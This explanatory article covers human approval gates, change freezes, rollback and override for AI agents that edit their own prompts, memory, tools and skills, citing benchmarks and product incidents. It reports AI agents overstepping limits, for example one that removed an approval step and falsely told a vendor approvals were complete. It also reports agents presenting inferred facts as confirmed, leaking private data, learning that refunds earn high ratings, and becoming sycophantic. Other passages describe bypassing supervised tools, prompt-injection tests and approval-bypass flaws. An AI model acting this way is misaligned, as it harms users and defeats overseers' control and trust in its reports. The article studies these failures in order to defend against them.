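# Human approval gates, change freezes and override controls for AI systems that modify themselves

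## How AI systems change their own behaviour, and the terms of change control

Change control is the set of rules an organisation uses to decide which changes to a working system may take effect, when, and who can undo them. Engineers designed these rules for changes written by people, but some AI systems now change themselves. For example, an airline's customer-service agent might keep cancelling bookings without asking the passenger first. A program that reads the agent's conversation records detects the pattern and adds the line "confirm before any cancellation" to its instructions. A second model reviews and approves the edit, and the new instructions go into service although nobody at the airline wrote them. Wang and Qi (2026) use this case in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* to illustrate what they call a self-improvement step. At the software company Uniphore, they built a platform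 that carries out such steps on deployed agents.

Self-modification, the broader term, covers any lasting change that an AI system makes to its own later behaviour, through its weights, prompt, memory, tools or settings. An agent that notices an error halfway through a task and tries again has not modified itself if the correction ends with the task, and Wang and Qi leave such corrections out. Storing information is not enough either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes agents that only preserve information between sessions from "self-evolving" agents, which update that information from their own experience while they run and later act differently as a result.

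### The parts that can change

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as looking up a booking, reading the fare rules and issuing a refund. Wang and Qi represent an agent as A = (θ, p, T, K). The weights θ are the numerical values the model learns in training. The system prompt p holds the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. The tool definitions T list the functions the model can call and the information each one needs. The skills K are written procedures, such as the steps for rebooking a missed connection, which the agent loads when a task requires them. Deployed products add memory (notes that carry over between sessions), settings (which model to use and which features are on) and permissions (which systems and data the agent can reach). The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions,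 memory and tools.

| Part | What a change might look like in the airline agent | Who or what usually makes it | Whether the old version survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on records of well-handled cancellations | A training pipeline | Yes, if the operator keeps the earlier model; no, if training overwrites the only copy |
| System prompt | The new line "confirm before any cancellation" | A person or a prompt optimiser | Usually, since a saved copy is only text |
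| Tool definitions | The cancellation tool gains a required "passenger has confirmed" field | A developer or an improvement loop | Usually, for the same reason |
| Skills | The refund procedure gains a step | A person or the agent | Only if something saves the file before each edit |
| Memory | A note that one fare class has new rules | The agent | Depends on the product |
| Settings | Human review of skill edits goes from on to off | The operator | Only if the operator keeps a history of the settings |
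| Permissions | The agent gains the right to issue refunds | An administrator | The earlier permissions are easy to restore; the refunds are not |

Developers increasingly leave the model's weights (the first row) unchanged. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, trace how the effort moved from weights to prompts and then to the surrounding harness. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, avoided retraining their support agent because the facts it needs change faster than a training cycle. Some researchers still favour weight updates. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) proposes storing each lesson as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to an otherwise unchanged model. An adapter takes up none of the limited text a model can read at once, but it works only with the model it was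 made for, whereas a written lesson can move to another model and stays readable. Readability matters a lot to anyone who has to approve changes, because a reviewer can object to the wording of a lesson such as "confirm before any cancellation" but has no wording to check in an adapter.

What "undo" means depends on the last column of the table. On Wang and Qi's platform, all four kinds of change leave the old version in place, so undoing one means writing back the previous text or switching back to the previous adapter. If nobody kept a copy, someone has to reconstruct the old version. In their experiments with prompt edits, restoring a saved copy brought back the original behaviour, but undos that a model had to write afresh did not. Even a perfect undo does not reverse the agent's past actions, so a rollback on Wednesday does not reinstate a booking that the agent cancelled on Tuesday.

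In many current products these parts are ordinary text files. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that its assistant, Hermes Agent, keeps its personality in SOUL.md, which the user writes, and its notes in MEMORY.md, which the agent writes. Both files go into the system prompt at the start of a session. The distinction between "prompt" and "memory" therefore depends partly on which file holds the text, and an agent that can write to its memory can in effect write to part of its prompt. OpenClaw, another personal assistant, has a similar layout. Its *Agent workspace* recommends, but does not require, that users put the files under version control, which would preserve earlier versions.

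Settings and permissions come last in the table, but they deserve close attention because they determine what the other changes can do. OpenClaw stores its settings and credentials outside the agent's working folder, but that folder is only a default location. Unless the user switches on a sandbox (an isolated environment), the agent's tools can reach other parts of the machine. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain that a prompt instruction cannot replace a permission restriction, because it only makes an unwanted action less likely, while removing the permission makes the action impossible. With its new prompt line, the airline agent will probably ask before cancelling, but it could still cancel without asking unless it lost access to the cancellation tool. Kaptein and colleagues also describe how an agent that can run code could get round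 a tool restriction by writing itself a function that sends email directly. Its messages would then bypass the email tool that the company supervises. They add that most agents now working inside companies cannot use code this freely.

### From a mistake to a standing instruction

*Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes agents that design agents, reduces the process to a cycle of reading from memory, acting, getting feedback and writing to memory. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) divides the writing step into two operations, "reflect" and "promote". It is a benchmark that tests whether such updates cause harm later, and in many of its test runs they did. The airline case shows the difference between the two operations most clearly.

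Suppose a passenger asks what it would cost to cancel a booking, and the agent cancels it. The harness stores a trace, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Feedback may then come from the passenger's complaint, a program that compares the booking database with the state it should be in, or a model that reads and scores the trace. In the reflect step, a model reads the trace and the feedback and records the lesson that the agent cancelled without confirmation. The agent has not changed yet, because the lesson is in a log that it does not consult when it talks to passengers.

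When the lesson is promoted, the loop rewrites it as a general rule and puts it in a file that the harness loads for every conversation. Each conversation then starts with "confirm before any cancellation", including conversations unlike any that produced the rule. A passenger who has already confirmed twice will be asked again, and so will a stranded passenger who needs the old booking cancelled before the last seat on another flight sells.

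Chen and colleagues divide promotion further, into proposing candidate updates, selecting one and committing it. For selection, they require one test of whether the update seems useful and a separate test of whether the system has the authority to adopt it. A higher score on past conversations is evidence that the update is useful, but not that the system has that authority. An airline, for example, might well have reasons for not wanting an extra question in every cancellation, and those reasons would not appear in the conversation traces.

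A change may also take effect some time after it is saved. Hermes Agent writes a new note to disk immediately but copies its notes into the system prompt only when a session begins. A user who deletes a bad note before the next session keeps it out of the prompt.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a scheduled job that moves notes into the system's long-term memory file. It runs at three in the morning by default and has three phases, of which only the last writes to the file. That phase ranks recent notes on six weighted signals. The quality of past retrievals has a weight of 0.30 and the frequency with which a note came up 0.24; the rest is divided among recency, variety of queries, recurrence over several days and density of concepts. Notes must also meet fixed thresholds, and the job excludes material from untrusted sources. It saves the previous file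 before rewriting anything and rejects a rewrite that would lose more than a quarter of the existing entries. These are sensible precautions against clutter and accidental loss, but none of the six signals measures whether a note is correct. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation described the job as opt-in; it now runs unless the user turns it off.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers a feature called "dreaming" for its hosted agents. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled review of past sessions that looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences and updates the agents' memory. The developer chooses whether updates take effect automatically or wait for a person to review them. *Dreams* explains that each run produces a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged, so the developer can reject the result and keep the original.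 *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that links each memory to the agent and session it came from. It also reports that agents at Netflix carry corrections from one conversation to the next, instead of relying on staff to update prompts and skills by hand.

Prompt optimisers start with a score to raise and a batch of test tasks. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes two of them. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts. It picks one, runs the agent on a few tasks, has a model read the complete records and propose a revision, and tests the revision first on those few tasks and, if it does better, on the full validation set. The pool retains prompts that score best on different kinds of task, even if their average scores are unremarkable. SkillOpt revises a skill file in a similar way, but caps the number of edits per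 step and keeps an edit only if the score on separate tasks strictly improves.

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a five-line system prompt to 103 lines and then to 195. Many of the additions were lessons tied to particular test tasks, including file paths, error messages and the exact text needed to pass the verifier (the automated check that scored the work). Some of this material is useful for the job itself, but some only helps with passing the tests.

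LinkedIn's loop runs on real customers. It usually starts once a week, combines and mutates candidate prompts over several generations, and discards any that break fixed business rules. In a two-week randomised trial against an agent with a hand-written prompt, the share of questions that customers resolved themselves was 9.0 percentage points higher, and the agent's routing accuracy was 30.6 points higher. The trial also changed the retrieval of help articles and the evaluation process, so the gains cannot be attributed to prompt rewriting alone. *Sports Agent* (2026) goes further by pairing a loop that refines the harness with one that retrains the model.

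The coding assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) used to record useful facts in a file that it loaded for every task. The facts went out of date as the code changed, but the assistant kept acting on them, so its developers replaced the file with one that the user maintains.

### Self-editing, software releases and human edits

People use "self-improving AI" loosely for situations that differ in who changes what. When the airline's loop adds a line to the agent's prompt, the AI system changes itself. When a coding agent writes a new feature for the airline's website and submits it for merging, the website changes but the agent does not. When an employee rewrites the service agent's prompt by hand, the employee changes the AI system, and Wang and Qi explicitly exclude such fixes from self-improvement.

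A real system can fit more than one of these categories. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) follows a coding agent through repeated sessions on a piece of problem-solving software. The agent can be described as changing other software, because its model and fixed instructions stay the same and it remembers nothing between sessions. It also shapes its own later behaviour, because every session begins with the log that earlier sessions left, and the tools they built remain in the workspace.

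The same controls can handle all of these changes, because each would replace an old version of something in a live system with a new one. Whoever wrote the new version, an operator can hold it back, test it, try it on a few users and restore the old one. However, a company that reviews only its code releases would miss prompt edits. LinkedIn's team found that these often work like policy changes, affecting when the agent hands a customer to a person, yet they reach users as configuration. When an agent modifies itself, the edited agent also produces the traces from which the loop derives its next edit, so a slightly wrong rule can influence later edits.

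### The basic controls

An approval gate is a point at which a proposed change waits until an authorised party accepts or rejects it. That party can be a person or, for some changes, a verifier. Wang and Qi make the choice depend on how reliable the verifier is and whether the old version is kept. Hermes Agent has an approval gate for edits to its own skills. The gate is off by default, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*; when it is on, each edit waits until the user approves or rejects it. Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes a change may not approve it, so at the airline, the model that drafted the new line should not also approve it.

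After approval, the airline begins a staged release, using the new prompt in a small share of conversations and expanding that share only if the measurements stay good. This limits the blast radius, which is the share of users, tasks or systems that a change can affect before someone undoes it. If passengers start abandoning their requests at the extra question, the airline does a rollback, which restores the previous version.

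A change freeze bars changes for a period, apart from named exceptions. The airline might freeze its agent's prompt over the Christmas peak while the agent keeps serving passengers. If a serious fault turns up during that time, an emergency exception, often called "break-glass" access, gives someone recorded, time-limited permission to bypass the freeze.

Override is a person's power to pause, stop, replace or reverse what an automated system is doing. It applies to the running system, whether or not a change is pending. For example, a supervisor who sees a run of wrongful cancellations can stop the agent from handling cancellations and give that work to staff. With a self-modifying system, the supervisor also needs a switch for the improvement loop, because the loop can keep writing edits from the traces it already has while the agent is paused.

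## How changes to prompts, memory and settings have gone wrong

An approval gate slows every change, including the good ones. Whether it is worth the delay depends on how often changes do harm and whether a check beforehand could have caught it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on agents that edit themselves and from companies' accounts of staff edits that went wrong.

### A benchmark for harmful self-edits

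Das and colleagues built their benchmark, SEABENCH, around a simulated personal assistant. Its fictional user, Alice Chen, has 2,220 records in 89 files, including her email, calendar, bank, health and travel records. The assistant can look up all of them, but which ones it should use depends on the task. For example, Alice's insurance number should go on a reimbursement form, but not in a message to a friend about dinner.

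The benchmark has 48 task sequences, each with five ordinary tasks followed by five safety tests. During the ordinary tasks, the agent gets feedback from a judging model on how well it completed the work, but not on how safely it behaved. It can then edit itself and try again. In each sequence the agent can edit only one part of itself: its controller files (which go into its system prompt), its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. Das and colleagues then switch self-editing off and give the safety tests to both the edited agent and a paired agent that never edited itself. Every test has a safe solution. Running the sequences with three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) gives 720 safety tests.

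Self-editing raised the share of test tasks the agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. Completion rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and editable part. The exception was Kimi K2.5 with tools and skills, where the edits suited the tasks that had prompted them but made the tools less useful for others. But the edited agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the paired agents failed none.

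The zero partly results from how Das and colleagues chose the tests, because they were searching for failures. For each sequence, they started with twelve candidate safety tests and kept five that the unedited agent had passed, so that agent had little chance of failing. A program then reworded each test up to five times to find a version that the edited agent failed while the unedited agent stayed safe. A failure counted only if a judging model could trace it to an earlier self-edit. This method works well for showing that a type of failure exists and how it comes about, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

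A fairer comparison includes every wording that the search tried, even those it discarded. In 3,435 attempts each at these difficult tasks, the edited agents behaved unsafely 1,105 times (about 32%) and the unedited agents 833 times (about 24%). In 514 cases only the edited agent failed, and in 242 only the unedited one did. Self-editing therefore added roughly a third to the number of failures that occurred without it. Even this gap may be larger than an operator would see in everyday work, because the search kept moving towards wordings that would make the two agents behave differently.

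Agents failed most often after editing tools and skills, on 134 of 240 tests (55.8%), compared with 93 of 240 (38.75%) after editing controller files and 89 of 240 (37.1%) after editing memory. In one sequence, an agent running on GPT 5.6 Luna wrote itself a tool for coordinating hiking trips. The tool collects a trip's bookings and redacts the booking references only if the caller switches redaction on. When the user, Alice, later asked for a reply to her hiking club, the agent produced an internal version that showed the references, then a version for the club that redacted them. The judge counted the first version as a privacy failure. The failure was mild, but redaction would be off by default every time the agent used the tool.

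The edits to controller files were often rules worded to apply in every case. Kimi K2.5 added an instruction to "assume standard delegation thresholds" wherever approval was needed. It later drafted an email telling a vendor's coordinator that internal approvals were complete for a contract it valued at $185,000 a year. The agent had in effect removed an approval step from its own work, although no task had told it to. After a failed task in a memory sequence, the same model recorded the lesson that it should present reconstructed information confidently and leave out any note that evidence was missing. It later summarized a workshop for which it had found no minutes, listing five commitments it had inferred largely from who had attended, and marked the summary ready for use.

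All of these edits make some sense as responses to the feedback, which rewarded complete and decisive answers and included nothing about safety. Chen and colleagues find a similar pattern across the research they survey, in which information that was legitimate where the agent learned it can become unsafe when an update makes it last longer, carry more authority or apply more widely.

### Misevolution

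*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines misevolution as self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. The researchers stress that this can happen without an attacker. They found it in all four places they looked: the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the arrangement of steps through which one or more agents produce an answer).

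In one of their memory experiments, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of software repair tasks and distilled strategies from its attempts. When they then asked it for harmful code, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without those strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies came from fixing bugs, so a reviewer looking for harmful content in them might well have found none.

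Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%. Deleting the strategies would restore the original behaviour, since the weights had not changed, but the agent would also lose what it had learned. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well operators can repair an agent once later updates have built on a bad one.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues put an agent through 100 rounds of simulated customer service and tested it after every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Judging from the logs, the cause appears to be a single event between rounds 50 and 60, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An operator who tested the agent at round 50 and approved it for another month would have had no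 warning of the collapse.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of the memory experiment with eleven newer models. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent check. Each of the 40 cases gave the model a record of past actions and feedback, then a new request. In the customer-service cases, ten of the eleven models went from few or no unsafe answers to at least 90% unsafe answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields tested. Because the researchers designed the cases, the results show what a misleading record can do to an agent, but not how often a working agent would build up such a record.

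The same report also contains a contrary result, in which an agent's changes to its own instructions made attacks less successful. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment, and allowed them to rewrite SOUL.md, their file of core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and ran 30 prompt-injection attacks on each. In these attacks, hidden instructions in a web page try to make the agent do something its user never asked for, such as handing over its access keys. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% for Qwen3-32B, from 23.3% to 13.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by only one attack out of 30 for each of the other two models.

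Liu and colleagues attribute this to what the agents had been reading. About 38% of the most popular posts on the forum and a quarter of a random sample were about safety and attacks, which they attribute to human interference in the forum's content. Agents that read a lot of warnings became more cautious, and a forum focused on other topics might have had a different effect. The tests also covered only resistance to attackers, whereas the SEABENCH failures involved privacy, invented facts and skipped approvals. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every self-edit makes an agent less safe. Much seems to depend on what the agent learns from and how it was first set up, since agents whose SOUL.md already put security first mostly left the file unchanged.

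### Prompt edits that skipped review

The experiments used simulated users. The best-documented effects on real users come from changes that people made to AI products, and several of those changes were very small.

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to the system prompt for Grok, the company's chatbot. The instruction was for Grok to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users found the instruction because xAI left the system prompt open to view, and the company removed it after they pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, but the change was detected only after it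 had reached the public, and detection depended on outsiders reading the prompt.

After a second edit, on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of the questions, including one about a baseball player's salary history and one about how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not name the person.

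The May case is more relevant to approval gates than the February one, because xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. In the statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company acknowledged that the process "was circumvented". If employees can deploy a prompt without review, the review works only when they choose to use it. xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

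Two months later Grok was posting antisemitic comments and invoking Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed the published instructions to tell the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed a different change. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update to other code on 7 July had unexpectedly restored a set of discarded instructions, and that the update was live for 16 hours. If that account is right, a reviewer who checked only edits to the prompt file would have missed the change, because the text came in through the software that assembles the prompt. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked the company which of the checks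 promised in May it had put in place.

### Changes that passed review

In April 2025, OpenAI released a bad update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, despite having a much fuller process. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Unlike the Grok edits, the update changed the model's weights through further training. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

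OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Its scores on the company's evaluation datasets generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update and later said that this was the wrong decision.

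The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation similarly learned that refunds brought high ratings. OpenAI also noted that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. A reviewer who approves changes one at a time could easily miss such an effect.

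OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned an opt-in testing phase for users to give feedback before a launch.

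A year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change to Claude Code | In force (2026) | What checks beforehand found | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort (how long the model thinks) lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent and wanted the old default back |
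| Old reasoning cleared when a user returned to a session after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | No fault | A bug kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality in several weeks of testing | A wider set of evaluations included one with a 3% drop |

A gate could not simply have caught the first change, because Anthropic's tests had correctly measured the loss of quality and the company had decided that faster answers were worth it. Users disagreed. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change, but most people stayed on the medium default.

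The second change was a routine way to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to drop the older reasoning once, because reprocessing it would be expensive. Instead, the code kept dropping reasoning for the rest of the session. The model continued working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of automated test, automated verification and trial use by Anthropic staff. The bug affected only sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

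Afterwards Anthropic ran its automated reviewer again on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code repositories, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging for automated review, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about three weeks after the bug went out. A retest on code known to be faulty also cannot measure how often the reviewer would raise false alarms on sound code.

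The third change added two sentences to the prompt, limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response unless the task required more detail. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so the limits must have seemed sensible. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. Anthropic said the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the two sentences may not account for all of the harm.

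Because the three changes reached different users on different dates, the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. It then promised tighter controls:

- a broad set of evaluations, run separately for each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt;
- continued testing of what each line of the prompt does;
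- new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit;
- guidance to ensure that a change meant for one model applies only to that model;
- a waiting period, wider evaluations and a gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence;
- more staff using the same version of Claude Code as the public, and more context for automated code review.

The first of these would probably have stopped the length limits, since a broader evaluation did detect the drop. It is less clear that gradual release would have exposed the caching bug. The bug affected only people who returned to an old session, so a small trial group would have produced few complaints, among feedback that Anthropic already found hard to interpret.

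### What a reviewer could have seen

None of the experiments on self-editing agents included an approval gate, so they don't measure how many bad edits a reviewer would have stopped, though the edits themselves give some idea. After working on insurance paperwork, one SEABENCH agent wrote into its controller files that all such tasks must include the subscriber's full member ID and group number, and called this "a permanent standing instruction". A user, Alice, later asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and to give him the full picture, including her insurance and banking details. The agent wrote a message containing her bank account number and balance. Although Alice had asked for these details to be included, the paired agent, which had no such rule, stayed safe.

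A reviewer could object to that rule, the hiking tool's redaction default or the February instruction to Grok without any special tools. To see the harm, they would only need to read the text and ask where else it will apply. However, a reviewer who sees only the insurance task might reasonably approve the rule.

Other edits look harmless even to a careful reader. Shao and colleagues let an optimiser improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds. The winning version used a standard technique, generating three answers independently and combining them, but the share of harmful requests the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful. Shao and colleagues found this only because they ran a safety test separate from the optimiser's coding score. The problems with the length limits in Claude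 Code and the GPT-4o update also needed a separate test to detect, but OpenAI had no release test for what went wrong with GPT-4o.

Sometimes the harm arises only when the agent uses what it has made. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks, the first harmless and the second risky. In one pair, the agent might write a tool to unpack an archive, then have to unpack another that could contain a path to a sensitive system file. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In slightly more than half of those cases, the tool had been vulnerable from the start, and a code review could have found the flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound and an approver would have been right to accept it when it was written, but the agent later used it without the necessary checks.

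Monitoring an agent while it works can catch some of these failures. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and blocks a response if it finds an unresolved risk. In a test on Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten of the harmful outputs that followed edits to controller files or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed edits to tools and skills. An agent's reasoning can look harmless even when it goes on to call a tool whose code contains the defect. A code reviewer is most likely to find this kind of defect beforehand, so using both checks would catch some failures that either would miss alone.

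A check can only catch a change if it covers the place where the change is made. The OpenClaw agents on Moltbook saved what they learned in six forms, including new text files, logs, edits to Python code, and changes to SOUL.md and skill files. An operator who required approval only for changes to SOUL.md would have missed the other five.

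## How an approval gate works, from proposal to release

With a well-built gate, the improvement loop can write the airline's new prompt line, "confirm before any cancellation", into a proposal but not into the live prompt. The gate saves the exact text, shows it to a reviewer next to the old version, and waits. If the reviewer approves, a separate program installs that text, checks that it is in place and logs the result. Leaving out any of these steps allows a particular kind of failure, and several of those failures have occurred in real products.

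### A proposal the agent cannot apply

The account the agent runs under should have no write access to the live version. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign-trade businesses that proposes new skills after reviewing past sessions. In its first open-source release, users had to confirm each skill, but only the front end (the screens the user sees) enforced this. A request sent straight to the server could have saved a skill that nobody had confirmed. In the current release, the agent's skill tool can only read and propose, and the server holds each proposal until the user confirms it. At xAI, an employee could similarly deploy a prompt for Grok without going through the company's review.

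The gate then has to lock the proposal's text. It stores a copy that the agent cannot edit and computes a hash, a short string derived from the text. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so a program can compare hashes to tell whether the text has changed since the reviewer saw it.

Without this step, a person can approve one thing and get another. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. Cursor, for example, showed users a command without its hidden arguments, and Claude Code could install the latest version of a plugin when the user had approved a specific earlier one. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw would still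 run the approved command "sh ./script.sh" after someone had rewritten the script. The advisories are examples of how approvals fail and can't be used to estimate how often they do.

The hash has to cover everything the change will use, which for a skill means every file in its package. A hash of the OpenClaw command would not have helped, because the command stayed the same. *EvoAgent* shows the user all of a skill's files and later applies the stored copy. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) likewise concludes that a gate must check the action about to run, not only the record of an approval. In its experiments, five controls built on that rule stopped 60 actions that went beyond what someone had approved.

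### What the reviewer sees, and who decides

The reviewer needs to see the difference between the old and new versions, the results of a dry run and tests, and the plan for undoing the change. For the airline, the difference is one added line. A dry run could replay last week's cancellation requests against a copy of the booking system and count how many passengers would get an extra question. The plan for undoing the change is to restore the saved earlier prompt, with a note that this will not bring back any lost bookings.

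AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action. It recommends storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer, and putting the main factors first so the reviewer doesn't have to read raw logs. A later section covers how much reviewers catch even with good material.

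The person who decides must have the authority to do so and must not have written the change. The gate has to check both against the person's login. The sample approval button in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sends the name "admin" to the server. That is fine for a demonstration, but in a live system anyone able to call the same function could approve under any name. Another Cloudflare sample, for changes that need several approvers, rejects a second approval from the same user, but it would need another check to stop the proposer from approving the change.

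Sometimes nobody answers an approval request. In Cloudflare's examples, the system sends a reminder after four hours, escalates the request after 24 and stops waiting after seven days. AWS recommends normally blocking the action if no answer comes. If a gate approved unanswered requests by default, changes would go through when no one was available to review them.

### One approval for one change

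In UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*, an approval record holds the hash of the change, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away, and a nonce (a random value that works only once). Before acting, the program checks that the approval has not expired, that the hash still matches the change, and that the nonce is unused.

The nonce prevents an old approval from being reused. Suppose a manager approves the airline's new line in March, the airline rolls it back in April after complaints, and the loop proposes the identical line in May. Its hash matches the March approval, so without a nonce or an expiry time the line could go live again without review.

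Expiry matters because circumstances can change before an approved action is taken. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They rechecked acceptable actions eight simulation steps after the first check. Between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the system.

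They then set each approval's lifetime by dividing the system's distance from its safety limit by how fast it had recently been changing. A network whose packet loss is far below the limit and barely changing gets a long approval, while one close to the limit gets a short one or none. This cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. The researchers also measured average performance in the sensor network, and it did not suffer.

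Usually, though, a prompt edit goes stale because someone edits the prompt again before the first edit takes effect. A time limit is a poor guard against this, because the second edit could come after a minute or a month. *EvoAgent* rejects an update if the skill has changed since the agent proposed the update. The check ignores changes to the skill's usage count, because otherwise popular skills would be almost impossible to edit.

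An approval gate has to find a single approval that meets every condition, because different approvals can satisfy separate checks. Santos-Grueiro gives an example that carries over to prompts. A manager approves an edit to version 7. The prompt moves on to version 8, and a second manager approves the edit for that version but then withdraws the approval. If the gate checks separately for an approval in force and an approval that names version 8, it finds the first manager's and then the second's, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

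### Applying the change once

A separate component should install the change, using credentials the agent never holds, because an agent with those credentials could skip the gate. In AWS's version, the reviewer clicks a button in an approval application, and only that application can resume the paused workflow.

The last check and the write must also happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise a manager could withdraw an approval after the program checked it but before the program acted on it. Santos-Grueiro built a component that performs the check at this point, and it slowed an operation of about 50 milliseconds by less than a millisecond on average.

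Pausing for approval creates a risk that the program will repeat actions after the pause. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, says in its documentation that a step containing a pause restarts from its beginning when the workflow resumes, so any code before the pause runs again. Code that emails the reviewer will then send two emails, and code that adds a line to the airline's prompt for a trial run will add it twice.

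Cloudflare's software avoids this by keeping a log of completed calls. When it resumes, it reruns the code from the top but takes the results of earlier calls from the log, so only the newly approved call executes. Developers can also write the operation so that repeating it does no harm. For example, it can replace the whole prompt with a given text instead of adding a line, which would be added again on each run. *EvoAgent*'s confirmations can be safely repeated in this way, so a user can also retry one that failed halfway.

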